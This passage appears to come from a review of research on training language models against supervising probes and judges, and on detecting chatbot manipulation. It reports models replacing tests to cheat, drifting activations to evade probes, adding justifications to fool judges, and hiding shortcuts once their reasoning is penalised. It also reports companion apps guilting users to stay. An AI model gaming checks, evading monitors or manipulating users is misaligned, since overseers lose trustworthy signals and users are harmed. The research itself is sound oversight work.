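3.5 − 3a = 1.55 − 3(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.825. Below 82.5% accuracy, cheating pays better on average.

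Real supervising models are rarely equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, so it is more useful to separate the two rates. With the rewards in this task, honesty pays when

sensitivity − false-positive rate > (1 − solve rate) ÷ penalty weight

where the penalty weight is the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3-point reward for correctness. At a weight of 1 and a solve rate of 35%, the gap between the two rates has to exceed 0.65. If the generator could solve only 20% of the problems, the gap would have to exceed 0.8, which takes 90% accuracy. At a solve rate of 50%, 75% accuracy would be enough.

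The formula also shows why a small penalty can be useless. With the penalty at half weight, cheating would still earn a reward of 2.0, against 1.55 for an honest attempt, even if the supervising model caught every cheat and never flagged an honest answer. The generator would therefore have no reason to hide its cheating. This matches what Wong and colleagues saw with weak penalties, where the generator learned to cheat despite the penalty.

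Easier problems reduced cheating, though not only by changing the break-even point. Without a supervising model, 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard set, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average. The break-even point can't explain this, because a cheat always earns at least as much as an honest answer when there is no penalty. Wong and colleagues suggest that when a generator often succeeds honestly, training reinforces more honest answers, so the cheat stands out less when it first appears. Doubling training to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

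### Errors that follow a pattern

Accuracy explains part of why the real supervising models did worse than the simulated ones. On a test set of coding answers, the standard probe caught 51% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the other answers. The gap between those rates, 0.41, is far too small for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%, a gap of 0.64, which is almost exactly the break-even point. Some cheating was therefore to be expected even if the generator learned nothing about its supervisor.

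A simulated supervising model with 70% accuracy matched or beat both the probe and the judge at suppressing cheating and preserving honest performance, even though its gap was only 0.4, about the same as the probe's and much smaller than the judge's. Its mistakes were random, so the generator could not learn anything from them. The real models' mistakes depended on features of the answer, and any feature that made a cheat more likely to pass also increased its expected reward.

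With the judge, many of these features were explanations or apparent justifications. The model added a section explaining its code after 5% of its cheats in runs without a supervising model, but after 29% in runs where the judge penalised it, although the judge was instructed to ignore the model's claims about its own answers. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the decline.

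A generator can get past a probe in two ways. It can change what it writes, switching to kinds of cheating that the probe was already bad at recognising, or it can change its internal activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated the two by running the same answers through the trained generator and the original model, then comparing the probe's scores on their activations. If both scores were low, the text itself was getting past the probe, and if only the trained generator's score was lower, its activations had drifted.

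The text changed first, and the activations drifted only after cheating had become common. A test of the finished generator would have missed this order. The drift was large at layer 22 of the model's 36, where the probe was reading, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9. The penalty was enough to cause this drift even though the training algorithm had access only to the probe's effect on the reward, not to its inner workings.

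A better-matched probe helped, but less than it first appeared to. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs, then used it to repeat those runs with the same seeds. The generator didn't cheat, and its activations didn't drift. This method couldn't be used in normal production, because it requires running the training once just to build the probe. With seven new seeds, the probe also prevented widespread cheating, but the activations drifted at least as much as with the standard probe, so the generator was learning to evade the probe even though its outputs looked fine.

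### Choosing a judge and the strength of the penalty

A fixed test set can miss differences between judges that matter during training. Before training, Qwen3 235B and the larger GLM 5.1 had almost identical results, with accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2% and sensitivities of about 67%, so a developer would have had almost no basis for choosing between them. But the generator trained with GLM 5.1 as its supervisor honestly solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges also tended to lose less accuracy during training, though Wong and colleagues tested only four judges and call for more testing.

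Letting the judge reason before giving its score did not reliably help. It improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training and reduced GLM 5.1's. The reasoning version of GLM 5.1 seemed more easily misled by comments that justified the cheat.

The researchers also varied how much the supervising model affected the reward by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold and the form of the intervention. Stronger signals suppressed cheating better. But when the supervising model dominated the reward, lowering the score that model gave became a more reliable way to earn reward than solving the problem. The most extreme version used a growing penalty at double weight. By the end of 40% of its runs, the generator had almost entirely stopped solving problems and instead returned a line of trivial code, blank space or gibberish.

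This collapse began with false alarms. On a hard problem, most answers in a group might be wrong, and the supervising model might have flagged many of them. A few empty answers were just as wrong but drew no penalty, so they scored above the group's average and the algorithm reinforced them. A chatbot trained against an oversensitive manipulation detector could plausibly go the same way, avoiding flags by becoming so bland that users wouldn't want it.

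Discarding avoided some of these problems. With probes, it prevented the activations from drifting, which makes sense because the generator never received a lower reward for a higher probe score. The generator could still learn to write cheats that the probe missed. With judges, discarding had no advantage over a penalty.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful cheat from the data, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. The labels counted an answer as a cheat only if it replaced the tests and also failed the real ones. An answer that replaced the tests but solved the problem anyway stayed in the data and earned the full reward. The generator learned from these harmless answers to replace tests, and then did the same on problems it couldn't solve.

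Williams and colleagues had suspected a similar process in their therapy conversations, but their filter had also missed some harmful conversations. In the coding experiment it missed none, so the harmless examples must have been enough to teach the habit. This suggests that a filter for manipulation should discard conversations that contain the habit as well as those that do damage. For example, it would discard every reply that hides a failed booking, even when the user had already changed their mind. Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and lowered their filter's threshold so that it would also remove many unsuccessful attempts.

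### Medical chat and biographies

They then tried to improve the results on the other two tasks by lowering the threshold and replacing the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, when the supervising model was a probe, discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In medical chat, the standard probe had not reduced sycophancy. The improved probe cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a supervising model, and honest performance fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut it by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought sycophancy to about the rate seen when the reward had no loophole.

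The improved probe was a poor classifier. On a test set, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 61%. A deployed chatbot that blocked nearly half of its harmless replies would be useless, but the same error rate did little harm in training. This is strong evidence for setting separate thresholds for deployment and training.

The same changes worked less evenly on biographies. Without a supervising model, the trained generator's detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its accuracy score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The improved judge cut the rate of invented biographies by 86.2 percentage points, whereas the standard judge had not reduced it at all. Accuracy rose to 0.32, still well below the 0.49 the generator reached when detail had its normal weight. The improved probe cut the rate of invented biographies by only 9 points. It had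 caught 68% of them in its test data but only about 30% of those in training. Both discarding and the easier data made the results slightly worse.

These tasks each had one known loophole, and the researchers could label every answer as honest or not. In medical chat, the label came from comparing the answer with a real physician's. No comparable labels exist for most manipulation, which makes it harder to choose a threshold and to notice when the generator is getting around the supervising model. All the results come from a single small generator, and larger ones might find more sophisticated ways around a supervising model.

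### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines whether a generator trained with the help of a lie detector becomes more honest or learns to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector, a probe trained to distinguish truthful answers from deceptive ones, helped label the generator's training examples.

A model trained against a deception detector can become honest or learn to evade the detector. When the model learned with GRPO, which repeatedly generates new answers and reinforces the successful ones, it could end up evading the detector and giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. It became honest if the detector was sensitive enough, or if training included a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. When it learned with Direct Preference Optimization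 (DPO), which uses a fixed collection of answers, the rate of deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector sensitivity.

With DPO, the generator learns from a fixed collection of answers. It sees the lies the detector missed, but it can't try variations on them and learn from the results. With GRPO, the generator does this in every round. A supervising model's sensitivity on a fixed set of answers therefore predicts its performance much better with DPO than with GRPO. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also wrote new conversations in each round, which may be one reason filtering moved it from false booking confirmations to subtler tactics.

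When Cundy and Gleave examined an example by hand, the lie detector's score depended strongly on whether the answer was true, even though the text was quite unlike the detector's training data. But the score also depended partly on misleading surface features, which is the kind of weakness that a search can find. They could write an answer by hand that exploited those features. They acknowledge that this analysis was subjective and covered only one example.

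### Judges that reason

If stronger judges are harder to exploit, letting them reason for longer might also help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, though they judged the general quality of answers instead of their harmfulness. They used ratings from a fairly capable open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" for training smaller judges, some of which scored answers immediately while others reasoned first. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three generators, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained generators' answers.

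After training, the smaller judges that reasoned agreed with the gold-standard judge only slightly more than those that did not, but the two groups differed greatly as supervisors. When a generator was trained with a judge that did not reason, its reward kept rising while its score from the gold-standard judge began to fall, a sign that it was exploiting the smaller judge. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, and generators trained with judges that reasoned for longer scored higher still.

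The answers were terrible. The generators had learned to decline the request and then vouch for the answer, and this formula earned scores as high from the gold-standard judge as from the judge used in training. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for a popular test called Arena-Hard. On that test's creative-writing questions, a generator based on the small Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several leading models of the period. Liu and colleagues had seen hints of such answers in early experiments and had added a rule against them to the gold-standard judge's instructions.

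The reasoning judges, which were trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, were better in that they copied that judge more faithfully. They seem to have copied its weaknesses too. When the final evaluator shares those weaknesses, a rising score can mean either that the generator is improving or that it has found a more general exploit. A person reading a few of the answers would have seen immediately which was happening.

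The stronger supervision also took a lot of compute, because the judge had to assess every answer the generator wrote, and a reasoning judge may write as much text as the generator does. Liu and colleagues set aside as many machines for the judge as for the training, and a full run took about 120 hours. A cascade like those used in deployment would need less compute, but the generator would then learn from the first stage's misses.

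### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may show a supervising model an intention that the answer conceals, as when the booking chatbot planned not to mention the error. But if the supervising model's verdict also affects the generator's reward, the generator can avoid the penalty by leaving the intention out of its reasoning.

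Google found an example in an existing training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes it as a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used terms associated with them, fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common.

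Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence, though from only two runs, that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

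Such accidents have also affected production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. This exposure makes the models' reasoning less trustworthy as evidence that they have nothing to hide, though it does not prove that they learned to hide anything.

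The obvious precaution is to reward the model only for its actions. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a training method whose reinforcement-learning stage grades only actions, because a grader that reads the reasoning teaches the model to trick that grader. An earlier stage trained the model on examples of reasoning, so the method still put some pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that even penalties on outputs can make a model's reasoning less open.

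### Keeping one supervisor out of training

One reason to train a model against a supervising model is that, if the reward has a loophole, finding the bad behaviour afterwards leaves the developer with a bad generator and the same reward that produced it. Wong and colleagues stress that monitoring is no substitute for a well-designed task, and a programmer could have closed the loophole in their coding task with a small change. The loophole that leads to manipulation is harder to close because it lies in what people approve of. A developer who wants to learn from users' ratings will need another signal to correct them, and the medical results show that even an inaccurate supervising model can provide a useful one.

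A supervising model loses value as evidence when it is used in training, which is the reason to hold one back. One coding run had 400 steps with 256 answers each, so the generator's rewards could reflect up to 102,400 verdicts. After that much training, a low rate of flagged answers might mean that the generator has stopped cheating or that it has learned to avoid the flags. If a separate supervising model judges only the finished generator, the generator can't learn from its verdicts during training. The developer can still weaken this audit by retraining with different settings until a generator passes, but that reveals far less about what the supervising model flags than a verdict on every answer would.

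These arguments are compatible, since a developer can train against one supervising model and audit with another. But it is hard to find an auditor that is different enough from the supervisor. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on the outputs of generators trained against Qwen3 235B. These judges had played no part in the training, yet their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, not much less than the 43% drop for Qwen3 235B itself. The margins of error were wide, and better prompts might have helped. Still, choosing an auditor from another company would not have been enough to avoid a misleadingly good result. In Liu and colleagues' study, the generators also thoroughly fooled the gold-standard judge, which had played no part in their training.

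An auditor is more likely to catch what the supervisor misses if it uses different evidence. If the supervisor used in training reads only the conversation, the auditor could also check the booking system's records. If the supervisor is a probe, a second probe on a distant layer might still work, because the activations drifted mostly in the layers around the first. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would rule out drift altogether, but every answer would have to be processed twice. Neither probe helps if the generator has learned wording that probes in general misclassify, so people still need to read some of its outputs.

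The audit also has to test whether the supervising model still works, separately from whether the generator behaves well. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, a probe with a very low threshold suppressed cheating completely. At first it flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest, and by the end it flagged almost none. But the generator's activations drifted throughout the run. When the researchers ran a stored set of known cheats through the trained generator, the probe caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The generator was not cheating at that point, but if it had started later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheats.

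## Recognising manipulation from the text of a conversation

Tests exposed cheating in the coding task, but no equivalent tests exist for manipulation. A supervising model therefore usually has to judge manipulation from the conversation, which often lacks facts needed to decide.

### What the verdict depends on

A chatbot on a lettings site might tell a user, "If you wait until tomorrow, you'll probably lose this flat." To judge this sentence, a supervising model needs information about the tactic, the chatbot's goal, whether the claim is true and the user's situation. Only the tactic, urgency, is visible in the words, and the model's verdict changes as it receives the other information.

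| What the supervising model knows | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| The sentence alone | Possible pressure, but an honest letting agent might write the same thing |
| The site has told the chatbot to get a signature today | More suspicious, though the warning may still be true |
| The site's records also show two other offers on the flat | A useful warning, which should pass |
| The records show no other interest in the flat | A false claim meant to rush the user, which deserves a veto |
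| There are two other offers, but last week the user said she signs things in a panic and asked the chatbot to make her sleep on big decisions | Doubtful, because a fair reply would mention the offers and also remind her of her own rule |

The site's motive alone doesn't show that the chatbot is manipulating the user, since many salespeople profit from telling the truth. The chatbot can also manipulate the user with a true claim if it uses the claim to exploit a known weakness.

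The developer also has to decide what question the supervising model should answer. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) separates the question of whether a message is manipulative from whether it is morally wrong. In the study of 1,035 people, some chatbots had harmful hidden aims and others had prosocial ones. A chatbot that secretly steers someone towards saving more money might pass under a veto prompt about harm but fail under one about manipulation.

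Even with a clear question, the supervising model usually lacks some of the evidence:

- **Private facts.** A chatbot may tell a user that her sister is taking advantage of her. Only the people involved know whether that is fair.
- **Hidden tool results.** The records that would confirm the other offers may never appear in the transcript.
- **Earlier sessions.** The generator may have a memory of the user that the supervising model never receives. Notes of this kind let Williams and colleagues' generator target gullible users, and they would help a supervising model notice the targeting.
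- **Later consequences.** A deployment veto has to come before anyone knows whether the user will regret the decision. A training veto could wait, but most users never report back.

Developers can show the supervising model the tool results and stored notes, because their own software holds both. They can also show it the generator's instructions, which may reveal the generator's aim. An outside company that sells a guard model may not have access to any of this.

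### Labelled dialogues from film and television

Much of the early research on detection used conversations between people. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Manipulation is fairly rare even in films, so they searched for 175 phrases that manipulators often use, such as "nobody cares about me", and trained a small classifier to find more candidates. A group of 17 college students then labelled the dialogues, with three students deciding whether each one contained manipulation. To count, the speaker had to be influencing someone's psychological state or perception for the speaker's own benefit. Students who answered yes could also choose up to three of eleven techniques, including intimidation and feigned innocence.

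Agreement among the three annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same answer on 2,915 dialogues but split on more than a quarter of the collection, even though each could read the whole scene.

The models did badly on the dialogues that all three annotators had agreed about. Of the 899 without manipulation, GPT-4 Turbo called 312 (35%) manipulative, and two small Llama 2 models called nearly all of them manipulative. Wang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity and other rudeness for manipulation. Rudeness is different because someone who swears while making an open demand isn't hiding anything, and a manipulator can be charming throughout.

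GPT-4 Turbo also missed about a third of the manipulative dialogues in the test set. Its overall accuracy was 65.7%, slightly worse than the 69% it would have scored by answering "manipulative" every time. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on collections of hate speech, insults and posts about mental health barely helped. Fine-tuning it on the film dialogues raised its accuracy to 76.8%, which suggests that detecting manipulation is a separate skill from detecting toxicity. The false-positive rate would probably be lower than 35% in ordinary conversation, because the search had favoured dialogues that resembled manipulation.

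Later researchers tried prompting the model to infer the missing aim from the text. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve, then use those summaries to help decide whether the dialogue contained manipulation. On a sample of about 875 dialogues, missed cases fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Accuracy improved from 67.7% to 72.6%.

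When Ma and colleagues checked the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues, 82% identified the right manipulator. The false-positive rate rose from about 35% to 41%, which they argue is worth it because early detection matters more in mental health care. That increase is harder to justify for a product veto, because nearly all of a chatbot's replies would be harmless.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used dialogue from the reality show *Survivor*, where contestants scheme against each other in groups, instead of dialogue from films. They collected 220 dialogues, half of them manipulative, and asked models to detect manipulation and name the techniques. Their prompt tells the model to list what each person says and does, including contradictions between the two, and then infer attitudes from the list. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.27 with a plain prompt to 0.42 with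 this one, and its F1 from 0.16 to 0.37.

These scores are much lower than Ma and colleagues' partly because naming the right techniques is harder than answering yes or no. The F1 of 0.37 is also hard to interpret because it is higher than both the precision (0.31) and the sensitivity (0.20) that Khanna and colleagues report, which is impossible if they averaged all three figures in the same way. The five annotators' kappa was only 0.429, so part of the models' apparent error may reflect uncertain labels.

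### Newer models and missing information

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are long out of date, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn users in real time when a chatbot was manipulating them. Their chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden harmful aim and a list of 17 tactics, and it used at most one tactic in each reply. In a pilot, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other at kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model classifier that read the conversation text agreed with them barely more than chance, at kappas between 0.01 and 0.11.

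Smith and colleagues gave up on the classifier and instead had the chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply. The interface based its warnings on that plan. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. The two people labelling the pilot's 100 replies disagreed so often that a developer would struggle to show that any classifier was reliable on them. However, a pilot of this size can't show that every current model would fail, and a better prompt might have helped.

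*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark published in June, also gave its judge more than the text that users saw. It had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and the judge, GPT-4o, read each model's private reasoning as well as its replies. Even with that reasoning, the judge may have mistaken caution for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency fell, but its scores for obfuscation and tactical deception rose. A model that lists every consideration and declines to choose can look evasive, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect more careful wording.

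Second models have had more success when they followed a whole conversation and only had to advise the user. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people used a chatbot to help them make decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest. When the chatbot had a hidden goal, users made the decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time. A weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned the user reduced this to 30.4%. When the chatbot was honest, however, adding the second model reduced the share of users who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points.

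The warnings worked least well in the hiring task, where the second model too often flagged honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Any useful comparison favours one candidate on some points, so good advice and manipulation can read almost the same. In simulations where language models played the user, the hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warning model, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. The small gain from a stronger model may mean that the main limit was the information it had about the situation.

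These results do not measure how accurately the second model recognised manipulation. A warning could work just by making people more cautious, although further simulations suggested that its specific advice mattered. A mistaken warning also does less harm than a mistaken veto, because a user can ignore the warning but never sees a blocked reply.

### SHIELD, a supervisor for companion chatbots

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested a supervising model designed for manipulation and related harms. Their system, SHIELD, is an ordinary language model with a prompt describing five kinds of risk in conversations with companion chatbots:

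- emotional over-attachment, such as a chatbot claiming real feelings or presenting itself as irreplaceable
- violations of consent and boundaries
- unethical roleplay, such as simulated abuse
- manipulative engagement, including guilt used to prolong a conversation
- encouragement of social isolation

SHIELD reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then returns either a warning to the user or a marker meaning that no intervention is needed.

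The researchers used language models to write 100 test prompts, 18 for each risk and 10 ordinary technical questions. Some of the 90 risk prompts raised emotional subjects in a healthy way, while others were meant to draw out a bad reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 1B, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout each answered every prompt once. Two requests failed, leaving 498 replies. A senior author with clinical experience as a psychotherapist labelled all of them and judged 64 (12.9%) concerning. The rate ranged from 10% for Llama 4 Scout to 16% for GPT-4.1.

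SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 concerning replies, a sensitivity of 59.4% (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 70.5%). It also flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies, so its specificity was 94.9% and its precision 63.3%. It returned no verdict on one further reply.

Ben-Zion and colleagues summarise this as a fall in concerning replies from 12.9% to 5.2%. The second figure is the 26 missed replies divided by all 498. It counts every flagged reply as removed, although the user would actually receive a warning. If SHIELD did remove the flagged replies, 5.9% of the replies that still reached users would be concerning.

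The main results used Llama 4 Scout as the supervising model. The researchers also tried three others:

| Supervising model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.4% | 94.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 93.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 94.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 100% | No vetoes |

Llama Guard 4, the only specialised guard in the comparison, caught none of the manipulative replies, though it had caught 82% of the openly harmful replies in the *BELLS-O* comparison. This is most likely because its training covered recognisable hazards such as violence and weapons, which don't include a companion begging someone to stay. It was also trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", which may have made it ill-suited to SHIELD's output format. The model might still be able to learn the task, but developers can't assume that a standard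 guard covers manipulation.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the choice among the three general models. SHIELD's full prompt defined each risk. Replacing the definitions with a few keywords reduced sensitivity to 46.9%, and giving only the names of the risks reduced it to 29.7%. The names-only prompt also lowered the false alarm rate from 5.1% to 2.5%, so part of the drop in sensitivity came from flagging less often overall.

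SHIELD's precision would be much lower in a product where concerning replies were less common. If only 1% of replies were concerning, the formula from earlier gives

precision = (0.594 × 0.01) ÷ (0.594 × 0.01 + 0.051 × 0.99) ≈ 11%

About eight of every nine interventions would be mistakes. For at least half to be correct at the same sensitivity, SHIELD would need a false-positive rate of 0.6% or less. The true share of concerning replies in companion apps could be well above 1%, but the 12.9% in this test can't be used to estimate it because many of the prompts were designed to provoke such replies.

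The labels are another weakness. Only one annotator assigned them, so we don't know how often a second clinician would have disagreed, and the film and television studies suggest that it could be often. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that there is no social consensus on proper boundaries for AI companions, and that their team was mostly male and European, with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience. A user who enjoys romantic roleplay might reasonably object to some of their labels.

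Each test also consisted of one message and one reply, so SHIELD had no information about whether the user had other friends, had heard the same appeal from the chatbot every night that week, or had asked it to stop. The same affectionate reply might be harmless to someone who chats for ten minutes a month but harmful to someone who has stopped seeing other people. The tests could not show whether SHIELD would wrongly interrupt a long and healthy friendship with a chatbot because one line looked too intense out of context.

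### Manipulation in a single message

Some manipulation can be recognised from a single reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand.

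One study found six tactics that AI companions used to keep users from ending a conversation. The companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, or suggest that leaving would hurt it. It might also press the user with questions or ignore the goodbye. In the most extreme cases it used the language of physical restraint, such as describing how it grabbed the user's arm.

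| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently be warm without them. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with scores from 0.91 to 1, where 1 is complete agreement. Their agreement was probably higher because they had developed the categories themselves.

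The user's goodbye is another reason for the high agreement, because it supplies most of the information a transcript would otherwise lack. The user has just said they want to leave, so the coders don't have to guess whether staying would suit them. In reply to a goodbye, "I exist solely for you" has an obvious purpose, and coders don't need private records to doubt the claim. The same words halfway through a romantic roleplay would be much harder to judge.

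A developer could therefore ask the supervising model only whether the user has said they are leaving and whether the reply tries to delay them. Some cases would still be hard to judge. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might introduce a reminder about medication or just an attempt to keep the user talking, and a veto at that point would come before it was clear which. De Freitas and colleagues used human coders, so their audit does not measure how many of these replies a supervising model would catch.

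The narrow question would also apply to only a minority of conversations. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found an explicit goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, where a developer would probably most want the check.

### Influence spread over many turns

A companion chatbot can also isolate someone without writing a line that a reasonable person would veto. If a user says she is tired and isn't sure about meeting a friend, the chatbot might reply that a quiet night in sounds lovely, which is good advice. If it gives much the same advice every time she mentions seeing someone, it may be steering her away from other people, but a supervising model that reads one exchange at a time would pass every reply.

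Replies that reveal almost nothing individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose that similar chatbots recommend staying in about 30% of the time when a user is undecided, and this one has done so on 16 of 20 occasions. If the occasions were independent, a chatbot with the ordinary rate would recommend staying in at least that often in fewer than one in 100,000 such histories. There could still be an innocent explanation, since this user might be recovering from an illness, so the supervising model needs information about her situation as well as the count.

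Yue and colleagues found that the tactics changed even within four-turn conversations. Vague or slanted framing was most common early on, and invented facts and false authority peaked in the middle. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency came mainly towards the end, so a test that stops after one reply would tend to miss them. However, the users were simulated, and nobody knows whether the same order holds over weeks of real use.

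In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 behaviours associated with emotional overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot or letting it decide whether a feeling was justified. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages showing such behaviour, so a random sample of single messages would give little idea of how intense those few relationships were.

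These signs appear in the user's messages and don't prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone. Nguyen and colleagues found observable harm linked to the relationship in only 10.5% of conversations, and they stress that attachment to a chatbot can be harmless. But a supervising model could use the signs to learn things about the user's situation that the chatbot's replies don't show. A reply that invites dependence is more worrying if the user has already begun to defer to the chatbot.

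Current open models were fairly good at finding signs of manipulation. Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7 read each message with up to five turns before it and five after. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives, a much higher share of positives than in the real conversations, so precision would be lower in use. Several of the best scores were for behaviours that appeared in only two to four conversations.

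The models never detected the remaining two behaviours, which were users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people and users returning to the chatbot compulsively. These are among the clearest signs of the isolation a developer would want to catch. But the data contained only five examples of one and a single example of the other, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the models would do with more cases.

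A deployment veto would not have the five later turns, because it has to decide before the user answers. A training veto can read the whole conversation, including how the user reacted, which helps it detect gradual influence. But even eleven turns are a small part of a long relationship. The users in this study donated 439 turns on average, and a pattern like the chatbot's advice about going out might show up only over months.

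A developer would have to keep a record across sessions to find such patterns, either the full text or a running summary of events such as each time the chatbot discouraged a meeting. A summary takes less work to read, but it contains only the kinds of events the developer thought to record. Both options store intimate details about people who may have turned to a chatbot for privacy. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models locally to avoid sending the conversations to outside companies.

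A developer who can detect a pattern must also decide what to veto. If a chatbot has suggested staying in seventeen times, blocking the last suggestion does nothing about the first sixteen, and the user would see a harmless sentence disappear for no apparent reason. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses based on recurring patterns. In deployment, the software could lower the veto threshold for that user's conversations or prompt the chatbot to encourage contact with friends. In training, the developer could discard the user's whole history, though this would also remove many good replies.

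## Whether detected manipulation matches actual influence on people

Even if a supervising model recognised every manipulative tactic, we still wouldn't know whether removing those tactics protects anyone. People resist a lot of pressure, and a fair argument can still lead someone into a bad decision. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the use of a tactic meant to bypass a person's reasoning, which is wrong to some degree even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the tactic works and the changed belief or action is bad for the person.

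Suppose an investment chatbot recommends a risky fund to someone with modest savings.

| What the chatbot writes | What the user does | Process harm | Outcome harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that everyone her age is buying before Friday | Ignores it | Yes | No |
| The same false claim | Invests and loses her rent money | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate account of the fund and its risks | Invests and loses her rent money | No | The same loss, but no manipulation caused it |

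A text filter can use only the first column, so it must give the same verdict in the first two cases. It should pass the third, even though the user ends up as badly off as in the second.

### What the EU's ban requires

The distinction matters legally because the European Union's ban on manipulative AI depends on outcomes. Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of actual or reasonably likely significant harm.

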